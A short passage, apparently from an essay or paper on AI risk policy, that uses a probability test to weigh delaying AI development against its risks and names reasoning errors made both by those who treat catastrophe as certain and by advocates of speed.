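Treating an AI catastrophe as certain has a similar effect. If *p*₀ is 100%, the right side of the test is zero, so even a delay with a 99% chance of becoming permanent passes. A high risk short of certainty still limits *q*. If a 50-year delay lowered AI risk from 50% to 25% at a hazard of 0.05% a year, it would be worthwhile only if *q* was below about 32%.

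It is also easy to compare the risk of launching now with only the background risk of waiting, and to forget that the postponed launch will carry some risk too. In the illustration with a 100-year delay, leaving out the remaining 5% launch risk would make the delay appear slightly better than launching at once, when the delay lowers the chance of a good outcome by four percentage points.

Advocates of speed make the opposite mistake when they treat every pause as permanent. This amounts to setting *q* to 1, in which case no gain in safety could justify a pause.
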